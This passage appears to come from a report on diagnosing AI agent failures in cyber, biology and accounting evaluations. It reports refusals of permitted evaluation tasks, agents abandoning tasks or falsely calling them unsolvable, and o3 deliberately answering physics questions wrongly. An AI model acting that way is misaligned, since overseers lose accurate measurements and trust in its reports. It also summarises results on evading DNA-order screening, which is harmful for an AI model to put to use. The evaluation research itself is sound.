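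5. Scale up. A program can search every log for fixed phrases, and a language model, called a judge, can label what a search would miss. The judge should cite the passage behind each label, because judges sometimes report things that are not in the log.
6. Check the judge against people who have not seen its labels. They should also label runs that the judge did not flag, or its misses will go unnoticed.
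7. Repair the suspected cause and rerun the task. A behaviour that is common in failed runs may be a result of the trouble and not its cause, so Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment.

Dubois and colleagues give an example from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers first read the logs, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways. The researchers then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a language model apply them. It labelled 99% of a 400-run validation set correctly.

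They later widened one category, indirect refusal, to include runs in which the agent abandons the task and claims it is unsolvable. This is sensible for finding runs worth repeating. But an agent that lacks the knowledge to solve a task may also call it unsolvable, so an evaluator who wants to distinguish unwillingness from ignorance should label these runs separately.

### Refusals, giving up and loops

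AISI analysed its 6,390 hacking logs in a similar way. Each of the nine models made ten attempts at each of the 71 tasks. Two developers, A and B, released the models between February 2024 and May 2025, and AISI numbered each developer's models from oldest to newest.

About 30% of the logs from model B4 were roughly 800 messages long. In these logs, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered this text into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded all of these runs as failures to find the flag.

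B4's refusals distorted its score more if they were concentrated on certain tasks. AISI's headline figure is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. If B4 had refused at random, it would still have made about seven real attempts at each task, and the figure would have changed little. But AISI plotted failed attempts at ten tasks that no model solved, and B4 ran hardly any commands on seven of them. So its refusals probably were concentrated, and its score is almost no evidence of its skill at those tasks.

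Other models gave up after an initial attempt. A1, B2 and B3 would claim that a task was impossible, ask the user for help, or write instructions for the user to follow. B2 ended one attempt by thanking the user for taking part and saying goodbye. The scaffold automatically told a model to continue whenever it made no tool call, but this encouragement was often not enough. Nobody answered the models' requests for information during the test, though a real user could have.

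B1 got stuck in loops of repeated tool calls, and A4 switched back and forth between approaches. The newest model from each developer, A4 and B5, almost never gave up on the ten unsolved tasks, and each solved 55% of all the tasks at least once. Giving up probably explains fewer failures in current models than in older ones. But 31% of B5's logs contained a warning about the developer's usage policy, so unwillingness had not disappeared.

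AISI did not repeat the runs without the refusals, so the study does not show how many more tasks the models could have solved.

Logs sometimes also reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would count against it. The researchers could detect this because o3 wrote down its reasoning. If a model sandbagged without doing so, it would appear from the log not to know the answers.

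### Faults in the tools and the scoring

A willing agent can also fail because the test is broken. Kirgis and colleagues collected several cases that evaluators found by reading logs:

- The research organisation Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the agent's environment lacked.
- A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.
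- CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. This led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline tasks of τ-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer under a written company policy. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and on which stronger agents did relatively worse than weaker ones. This pattern is a good sign that a task is faulty, because an agent that follows the policy carefully will fail a task whose answer key breaks the policy.

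They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents.

The two averages imply that agents reliably solved only about 2% of the faulty tasks, which is why removing those tasks doubled the score. Agents might have failed some repaired versions too, but their failures on the broken ones are not evidence of any deficit.

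### The first mistake and what follows it

After an evaluator sets aside refusals and broken tests, the remaining failures come from agents that attempted a fair task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on harmless tasks and built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from them. The agent worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 of the runs, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

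Two people looked for the first mistake in every run. They counted a step as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs into categories and labeled each as either an original error (a root fault) or a consequence of an earlier one.

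After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. A step was also 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong:

| Type of task | Chance of a mistake after a correct step | Chance of a mistake after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal work | 5.3% | 58.1% |

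Hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout a run, so these figures do not show that one mistake causes the next, though self-conditioning could also contribute. At the rates in the table, a streak of wrong steps lasts only about two steps on average, and roughly 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. An agent can return to sensible work on top of a wrong result, and someone who reads only the end of the log will then see nothing wrong.

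Recovery depended heavily on the type of task. Agents solved the task after a first mistake in 72% of software runs but only 19% of terminal runs. Within each group, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, since an agent can see what to fix from a failing software test. The tasks differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, agents should recover less often when they plan a laboratory experiment, which gives no feedback until someone carries it out.

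The most common mistakes were faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts at something that had already failed. Most of these resulted from earlier errors. The table gives the results by family of mistake. The last column is an approximation derived from the published counts.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that are root faults | Share of all root faults |
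|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 7% | 75% | 11% |
| Memory | 1% | 74% | 2% |
| Five other families | 12% | 42% | 11% |

Planning and reasoning errors together account for about 41% of the agents' root faults. They also account for 46% of first mistakes, compared with 24% for action errors. An evaluator who counted error messages would instead conclude that the agents mainly had trouble issuing commands. Most faulty actions are symptoms of other faults, but there are so many of them that they still make up about a third of root faults.

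In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single mistake that decided the outcome. Those runs went wrong gradually, so an evaluator has no single step to fix.

### Which faults need subject knowledge

Using Rahman and colleagues' definitions, mistakes can be roughly sorted by whether a helper would need to know the subject to catch them, though they did not sort them this way themselves. A careful person without expertise could catch an agent that overwrites good work, repeats a failed command unchanged, forgets a sub-goal or stops before the work is finished. A helper would usually need some expertise to see that an agent has misdiagnosed a fault, invented a function that does not exist, or run a test that checks the wrong thing.

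The most common single mistake was choosing a strategy that could not achieve the goal, which a novice would often miss. However, the planning and reasoning families of mistakes also include ignoring an explicit instruction and ignoring evidence the agent had already gathered, and a novice could catch many of these.

Some faults count as errors of domain knowledge in one task but not in another. For example, a wrong option in a command is a domain error when the task is system administration, but not when the task is to analyse biological data, because a programmer who knows no biology could fix it.

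An agent may work clumsily because it lacks domain knowledge. According to *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software, some agents failed because they lacked specialised knowledge, for example of cryptography. Agents that could not understand the code often tried things at random. Their logs would look disorganised, but a tidier scaffold would not have supplied the missing knowledge.

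For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the person who wrote a set of security challenges read the logs of three agents that had failed them. All three agents understood one of the challenges well at the start but still did not solve it.

The names of failure categories can be misleading. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) attributes 42% of 200 failed runs to "capability gaps". Its typical example is an agent that describes the right attack but gets the command wrong, which is an execution deficit. It attributes the other 58% to failures of search and record-keeping by agents with adequate knowledge, citing their earlier successful tool calls as evidence of that knowledge. But an agent can use a tool correctly without knowing when an approach is hopeless, so some of the 58% may be knowledge deficits.

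Poor tool use is a less likely explanation for failures by newer models. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested models on 160 accounting tasks and analysed 74 failures by the three best (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1). Reasoning failures made up 59% to 79% of each model's total, and none of the 74 was a failure of tool use. A scaffold modelled on a real accounting system raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points.

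In one case, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written authorisation. An accountant would probably have noticed the error, but a novice might well have missed it. In seven other cases, a model worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it. A novice with good notes could have caught those errors. The benchmark's designers selected tasks on which earlier models had scored poorly, so these proportions may not hold for accounting work in general. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an agent that failed must have known the subject.

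### How reliable the judges are

Model judges are very good at spotting refusals but much worse at finding the mistake that started a failure. Rahman and colleagues gave six models the logs of failed runs and asked them for the exact step of the first mistake. On software repair, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding 26.8% of first mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.6 found only 7.2%. On terminal work, GPT-5.5 did best, finding 32.3%.

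The judges were often close to the right step. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in 49% of failed software runs. It found the exact step in 63% of failed biology runs, but there were only 38 of these and they were much shorter. Stronger models have appeared since, and training also helps. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs, located first mistakes better than the six large models.

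If an agent partly makes up for an error in later steps, the original error's role in the failure can also be harder to see, as *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out.

Judges also differ in how readily they report mistakes. When asked whether a software run contained any mistake, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the faulty runs. An evaluator who used only one of these judges would get a badly distorted failure rate.

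Sorting mistakes into categories adds another source of error. Researchers measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rahman and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 when identifying the first mistaken step. Two judges reached 0.66 on the family of a mistake and 0.64 on whether it was a root fault, but only 0.30 on its exact category. If chance agreement were 5%, a kappa of 0.30 would mean the judges chose the same category only about a third of the time. Both judges were Gemini models and may share errors, so even good agreement between them does not guarantee accuracy.

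Whether a failure reflects a lack of subject knowledge often depends on these fine distinctions. "Flawed strategy" and "ignored a constraint" belong to the same family, but only the second is easy for a novice to catch. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from single categories, and their data cannot be used to reliably separate generic faults from faults of subject knowledge.

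Human readers have limits too. The check of the τ-Bench tasks by Kirgis and colleagues agreed with one by a team at Amazon on 41 of 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, flagged 24 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but also nine that they considered sound. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that finding the decisive step may take substantial expertise in the subject. An evaluator of a harmful biology task would therefore need a biologist to read at least the log steps that a judge has shortlisted.

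### One log with two diagnoses

Suppose that an agent receives 40 years of daily temperatures from one weather station and has to estimate the warming per decade. The correct answer is 0.3 °C. The agent submits zero, and its log contains these steps:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | The agent read the station's history file, which lists its instruments, its repairs and a move to a site 120 metres higher at the start of year 21. It wrote "site history read" and went on. |
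| 9 | The scaffold replaced steps 1 to 8 with a summary that left out the move. |
| 10 | The agent fitted a straight line to all 40 years and found no warming. |
| 11 | It noted that this was surprising and decided that daily weather was hiding the trend. |
| 12–15 | It tried to calculate monthly averages. Three commands failed because of the date format, and the fourth worked. |
| 16 | It fitted a line to the monthly averages and again found no warming. |
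| 17 | It submitted zero. |

A search for error messages finds the three failed commands. They did not change the result, because the agent eventually got its averages. The agent made the wrong decision at step 11, but it was responding to the result of step 10.

The decisive error was fitting one line across the move. Air is colder higher up, so the move lowered the readings by about 0.8 °C. In a straight-line fit, a drop of that size halfway through the record cancels a warming of 0.3 °C per decade.

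The model may have the knowledge that a move distorts the trend in a temperature record, but the agent may have lost track of the move when the scaffold condensed its history. That would be an execution deficit, which anyone could make up for by keeping the history file in view. Alternatively, the model may lack that knowledge, in which case it would have fitted the same line even with the file in view. That would be a knowledge deficit. The agent wrote nothing about the move at step 3, which fits the second explanation, but it might also have written nothing if it planned to deal with the move later.

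To decide between them, the evaluator can restore the files and history as they were just before step 10 and continue the run in four versions, 20 times each:

| What the agent receives | If it had lost the fact | If the model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| An irrelevant note of similar length | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| The full station history again | Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails |
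| The history and an explanation of how to correct for a move | Mostly succeeds | Mostly succeeds |

The third version should contain the whole history file, because a note mentioning only the move would reveal that the move matters. If the agent succeeds in about half of these runs, the model probably has knowledge about moves but does not apply it reliably.

The repetitions are necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with this by rerunning a suspected step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues in its title that blaming a failure on what came earlier in the run requires changing that history and rerunning the agent to see whether the outcome changes.

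*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) applies a similar design to attacks on websites. If an agent identifies the wrong weakness, the evaluator's software supplies the right one before the agent tries to exploit it. The paper also tests agents with and without a store of verified knowledge, which helps show whether a failure came from missing facts or poor execution.

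## Knowledge tests and agent tasks compared

Models that fail agent tasks have often done well on question-and-answer tests in the same field. Such a model may have an execution deficit, meaning that it knows the subject but cannot finish the work. Or it may lack knowledge the task requires, if the questions covered different knowledge or the model saw the answers in training. The comparison is most informative when the questions and the tasks concern the same cases.

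### Judging an action and carrying it out

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *From Evidence to Action*, using SafeActBench, a set of 656 harmless cases from areas such as customer service, healthcare administration and smart-home control. In a typical case, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to find the right charge, check that it is a duplicate and confirm that the rules allow one.

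In 86 cases, the model only judges a proposed action and answers "allow", "block" or "defer". In the other 570, it works as an agent and has to look up the evidence itself, and a program then checks the run. An agent passes a single-action case only if it gathers all the required evidence and then takes exactly one correct action, so it fails if it pays the right refund without checking the rules.

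Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two scaffolds. The table shows Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold and the open model GLM-5.2 in its developer's scaffold.

| Type of case | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Investigate, then rightly do nothing | 63.4% | 34.3% |
| Take one action | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Take several actions in a fixed order | 60.6% | 12.1% |
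| Take several actions in any valid order | 65.9% | 34.1% |

The two models did equally well as judges, but Opus 5 completed almost twice as many single-action cases.

Most failures came from acting before gathering all the evidence. Opus 5 acted too early in 38.8% of the single-action runs in which it acted, and it always succeeded when it gathered all the evidence first. These figures imply that early action caused about 96% of its failures on single-action cases. Across all ten combinations of model and scaffold, agents acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. When they had the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time, and the tenth succeeded 83% of the time.

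Execution was probably so reliable at that point because the agent had only one tool call left to make, and the details it needed were in records it had just read. The cases in which agents gathered everything may also have been easier. Cases with several actions left more room for error. On fixed-order cases, for example, Opus 5 carried out at least one action but failed to complete the workflow correctly in 27% of its runs.

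The number of steps explains only part of the gap. A single-action case averages about 6.5 look-ups plus the action, or 7.5 steps. If Opus 5 got each step right 97.7% of the time, it would complete 0.977^7.5, or 84%, of the cases. That would account for a little over a third of the drop from 97.7% to 60.3%.

Lin and colleagues also had two of the models judge and carry out the same 100 single-action cases, because the main comparison used different cases for the two tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 95% correctly and completed 52%. GLM-5.2 judged 97% correctly and completed 28% in one scaffold, and judged 99% correctly and completed 33% in the other. Differences between the cases therefore can't explain the gap. All the proposed actions in this test were correct, so a model that always answered "allow" would have scored 100% on judging, but both models rejected all 24 faulty proposals in a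 separate check.

In another test, the agent also received the proposed action, so it only had to find the evidence and give a verdict. The gap for Opus 5 in Claude Code was only 5.1 percentage points. An agent may be able to work out much of what it needs to check from the proposed action. But this test scored only the verdict, so an agent could pass without gathering all the evidence, which probably also narrowed the gap.

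When an agent acts too early, the reason isn't obvious. It may know that the refund rules matter but not look them up, which is an execution deficit, or it may not realise that they matter, which is a knowledge deficit. The judging test can't distinguish these because the researchers chose the evidence that the model saw, so the test didn't measure whether the model knew what to check, which is part of the expertise.

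When the researchers made a decisive record unavailable, three models still acted in about half of their runs. Warning the models that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe had no clear effect. When the researchers presented the relevant tool results together, Qwen3.8-Flash acted in 13 of 43 runs, down from 23. The effect on the other two models was smaller and could have been due to chance.

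### Question scores in biology

Biology has some of the most demanding question sets. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The later version had these scores:

| Question set | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, especially experiments that have gone wrong | 52.0% |
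| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with selected high-concern viruses | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Advanced knowledge that very few experts have | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any expert who had taken it. The test has 322 questions, some with images, and covers practical knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory. GPT-5.5 also outscored every expert on the other three question sets, except for one person who had answered only two of the World Class Bio questions.

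Percentages on a knowledge test can't be compared directly with percentages on an agent task. A model that scores 52% on very hard questions and 75% on a moderately hard task may be better at answering questions. Comparing each score with experts' scores on the same test helps, provided the experts are equally well suited to both tests.

### Agents that beat the experts

Agents did better than most experts on ABC-Bench, a set of three biology tasks. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models ten times on each task and paid biologists to attempt the same tasks. The biologists had PhDs or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

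| Task | Range of agents' scores | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments for assembly | 70–100% | 33% |
| Evade the screening of DNA orders | 39–78% | 22% |
| Program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA | 51–100% | 20% |

The scores include partial credit and leave out refusals. Every agent beat the median expert on each task for which it had a usable score. Only four agents had a usable score on the screening task, because the other four refused all or nearly all attempts.

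Agents were weakest on the screening task. All four that attempted it scored lower than on fragment design, Claude Sonnet 4 by 57 percentage points. Liu and colleagues point out that fragment design and robot programming follow well-documented methods, while the screening task has no published protocol and requires new reasoning. The screening and fragment design tasks use similar software, so trouble with tools probably doesn't explain the drop. But the screening task also includes fragment design, which gives agents more chances to make a mistake.

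A biologist can know the subject well and still score 20% on a task that requires a working program, so the experts' low scores don't necessarily mean they lacked knowledge. They made some mistakes in biology, but they also made programming errors. Liu and colleagues say that an expert would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand instead of writing code. They corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before scoring the experts' work.

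A laboratory trial gave clearer evidence of an execution deficit. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot to carry out a harmless DNA assembly with a commercial kit. A person set up the equipment and told the model where everything was. When a program would not run, the person pasted in the error message and asked for a correction. The model consistently fixed the error in one attempt, and all three assemblies worked.

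The model had done worse in simulation, even though it had software there for testing its programs. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always use this software thoroughly. If so, the model's deficit was in execution, and the person in the laboratory made up for it by running the program and passing on the errors, which takes no knowledge of how to fix them.

Agents also do well on some harmless biology tasks. On *BioAgent Bench* (2026), which covers routine analysis of biological data, leading models solved most tasks without a specially built scaffold. Agents in biology therefore do not always show a gap between knowledge and task performance.

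A benchmark's scoring rule can also make a gap look larger or smaller. An agent that always meets three of four requirements would score 75% with partial credit, as on ABC-Bench, but zero on SafeActBench, which gives credit only when every requirement is met. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that choices about how to design, run and score agent tests strongly affect what the results imply about risk, and that evaluators often don't explain these choices.

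### When refusals hide the result

SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 as an agent and called the results strong but less conclusive than those on the question sets. On ABC-Bench, the model matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't set a record on any. SecureBio's reviewers found strong biological reasoning in the logs, along with simple tool errors such as bad indentation in a submitted program.

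The results were hardest to interpret on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which agents use specialised biological AI models to plan, produce and check protein designs. GPT-5.5 refused most of these tasks so often that few complete attempts remained. In those attempts, it did about as well as other leading models.

On one ABLE task, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but often continued with an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. Scoring those runs as zero would understate what the model can do, and excluding them would leave no runs of that task. SecureBio's results are therefore little evidence that GPT-5.5 knows more than it can carry out.

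### Choosing a biological tool and using it

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models 61 questions about which biological software suits a given purpose. The same models then had to operate two such tools, one that predicts how viruses might escape immunity and one that designs proteins.

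Many models scored around 80% or higher when a question only described what the software should do. On questions that described a realistic project, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that rarely refused also did worse. The project questions were not reworded versions of the simple ones, so they may also have been harder in other ways.

Agents had mixed success operating the tools. They usually understood what the software was for and approached the work sensibly, and many failures came from a single mistake. Lee and colleagues think a diligent user, even one new to the software, could probably prevent many of these failures, but they did not test this.

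The mistakes on a harmless fluorescent protein show how hard they can be to classify:

- Grok 4.3 often noticed that its computer had no graphics processor and gave up on the design software, although its instructions said that the computer was adequate. Anyone could have told it to carry on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 often produced a protein of the wrong length because it did not allow for gaps in the source data. Agents stopped making errors of this kind when the prompt gave the expected length. This suggests missing knowledge, but the hint may also have reminded them of something they knew.
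- GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a protein without the required first amino acid, although the omission was visible in its output. It probably knew the rule, but a novice would not have spotted the mistake without asking it to check.

More biological detail in the prompt did not reliably help. The most detailed prompts improved results on the fluorescent protein, but agents redesigning an influenza protein did worse with more detail. Refusals by the strongest models complicate that comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have distracted the agents from data they needed. Supplying a fact therefore may not raise an agent's score if the agent lacks a different one.

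### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose that a model answers 90% of the questions on a statistics test but completes only 20% of analyses like the one of the tomato seedlings. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Execution deficit.** The model chooses the right method but overwrites its files or submits unchecked results.
- **Recall without usable skill.** The model can explain what a mixed-effects model is but does not recognise that seedlings on shared trays call for one.
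- **Contaminated questions.** The model saw the test questions and their answers in training, so its score overstates its knowledge of statistics.
- **Omitted knowledge.** The test covers textbook statistics, but the analysis also requires knowing how greenhouse staff record heights and what mistakes they make.

How much the model helps a user depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is execution, a careful novice can get much of the benefit of the model's knowledge. If the model can only recall facts, it mostly helps people who already know when to apply them. If the questions are contaminated or omit essential knowledge, the model may be no better at the task than the novice.

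An evaluator can distinguish the explanations with four follow-up tests. The table shows the score each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the gap.

| Explanation | New questions on the same topics | Questions about decisions in the task | Task with a reliable executor | Task with the missing facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution deficit | High | High | High | Low |
| Recall without usable skill | High | Low | Low | Low |
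| Contaminated questions | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Omitted knowledge | High | Low | Low | High |

The new questions should be as hard as the old ones, and the evaluator should keep them private. Both sets should also be large, because a drop in score is hard to measure precisely with few questions. If a model answers 18 of 20 old questions and 15 of 20 new ones correctly, the drop is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 38. With 200 questions in each set and the same percentages correct, the interval would be about 8 to 22.

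In the questions about decisions, evaluators should ask the model what it would check next before showing it any evidence. Otherwise, as in the judging test in SafeActBench, a model that cannot identify what to look for may still score well. For the seedlings, an evaluator could describe the data and ask how to analyse them without mentioning that the trays matter.

Earlier experiments showed that it is difficult to supply an executor or the missing facts for real tasks. If each addition raises the score on its own, the model probably has more than one deficit.

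### Which explanations fit the evidence

Contamination is unlikely to explain the gap in SafeActBench. The models judged and carried out the same 100 cases, and they had to judge each from records of invented people and companies. The gap more likely comes from poor execution, not knowing what to check, or both.

RAND kept its tool-selection questions private, which makes it less likely that models had seen the answers. But models may also have seen the solution to an agent task. The protein-design software in RAND's study came with a tutorial on redesigning the same fluorescent protein the agents were given, though the agents still had to adapt the tutorial to their own set-up. Published solutions like this raise task scores and can hide a gap that would appear on an unfamiliar task.

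If models recall facts better than they apply them, we would expect both the drop on RAND's project questions and the agents' weaker performance on ABC-Bench's screening task. Neither result is decisive, because the harder versions also differed from the easier ones in ways other than the need to apply knowledge.

Omitted knowledge is a greater concern for hands-on laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that existing tests arguably miss physical bottlenecks in developing a biological weapon. Epoch AI was uncertain how much these bottlenecks matter and suggested that finding out would probably require trials with people doing laboratory work. Neither a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test nor a perfect score at programming a robot shows that a novice could do the remaining work by hand.

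Tests also become less useful once most models do well on them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide much information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult ones. On SafeActBench's judging test, all five models scored at least 94% with the better of their two scaffolds. When scores are that close to 100%, the questions can't show which model knows more, so a difference in agent-task scores could come from either knowledge or execution.

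SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends such tests partly because they can help rule out capabilities. A low agent score is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the model also fails easy questions about the decisions in the task. A high score on the questions does not show that the model would help someone cause harm. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of a model or a configured system from tests of how access to AI changes human performance, and only the second kind measures uplift directly.

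## Results that changed with better tools and larger budgets

Evaluators sometimes repeat a failed test with the same model after improving its tools or raising its budget. The model's weights stay the same, so a large gain shows that the first score understated what the model could do. If the evaluator switches to a newer model, some or all of the gain may come from the new model.

A model can also be updated under the same name. AISI's first success on its Cooling Tower range came from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one that had failed there, so it was not a retest of the same model.

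### Three evaluations from 2024

In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tested whether language models could find and trigger memory errors in small programs. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their present state. However, each model had to answer immediately in a fixed format, and could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right.

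Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, repeated some of Meta's tests with a system called Naptime, which gave models room to reason, a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps. On the buffer overflow tests, which involve programs that write past the end of their allotted memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score with one attempt rose from 0.02 to 0.71 out of 1. Retries alone would not have achieved this, because twenty attempts in Meta's set-up reached only 0.20.

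Naptime helped less in the advanced memory corruption category. Project Zero announced a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo, which needed twenty attempts to reach 0.76, had started from 0.16. Better crash detection alone had already doubled its one-attempt score to 0.32. Some programs also had an easy solution that the test's designers had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it and used the same crash detection in both set-ups, Naptime's gains were much smaller.

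Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a similar jump on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking challenges. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported that their agent solved 81 of 85 challenges (95%), and compared this with Google DeepMind's published rate of 29%. But DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, while Palisade's agent ran on GPT-4o with plans written by o1-preview. In a fairer comparison from Palisade's own runs, GPT-4o solved 43 challenges in a simple scaffold with ten attempts at each, and 79 in the improved scaffold with five attempts, when it also wrote the plans.

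The table sets the published comparisons beside those that hold the model fixed:

| Test | Published comparison | Same model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 to 1.00 | 0.02 to 0.71 with one attempt, 0.20 to 1.00 with twenty |
| Advanced memory corruption (repaired) | 0.24 to 0.76 (before the repair) | 0.26 to 0.32 with one attempt, 0.32 to 0.55 with twenty |
| InterCode-CTF | 29% to 95% | 51% to 93% |

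No single change explains Palisade's result. Starting from 81 solved challenges, removing the extra software packages reduced the total by three, and so did removing the planning step. The scaffold change with the largest effect was removing a feature that makes the model write its commands in a fixed format, which reduced the total by eight.

Both benchmarks are far too easy for current models, and Turtayev and colleagues already considered InterCode-CTF saturated in 2024. Willison (2024) reports in *1st November 2024* that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a previously unreported flaw in real software, the SQLite database, in time for the developers to fix it before release.

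In its 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, METR found that the models did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

When METR later judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk, it relied not only on test scores but also on the model's reasoning traces and on OpenAI's statements about elicitation, training and expected capabilities.

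### Larger token budgets

When AISI measures time horizons, it deliberately limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task and runs them in a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do, but they keep results comparable over time and prevent the newest models from solving so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI has six tasks that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them within the token limit, and when AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth in every attempt. An evaluator who saw only the capped result might have concluded that the model lacked a skill the sixth task required. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects performance to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. Runs of that size are cheap enough that many attackers could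 afford far more than 2.5 million tokens.

Other AISI researchers measured how much the budget matters across several fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual, summaries of earlier work when the context grew long, and many chances to submit an answer. The table shows the average gain from extending the usual token limit to the new one:

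| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

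The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gains in software may have been small partly because the limits were already generous. All ten models tested on AISI's cybersecurity capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

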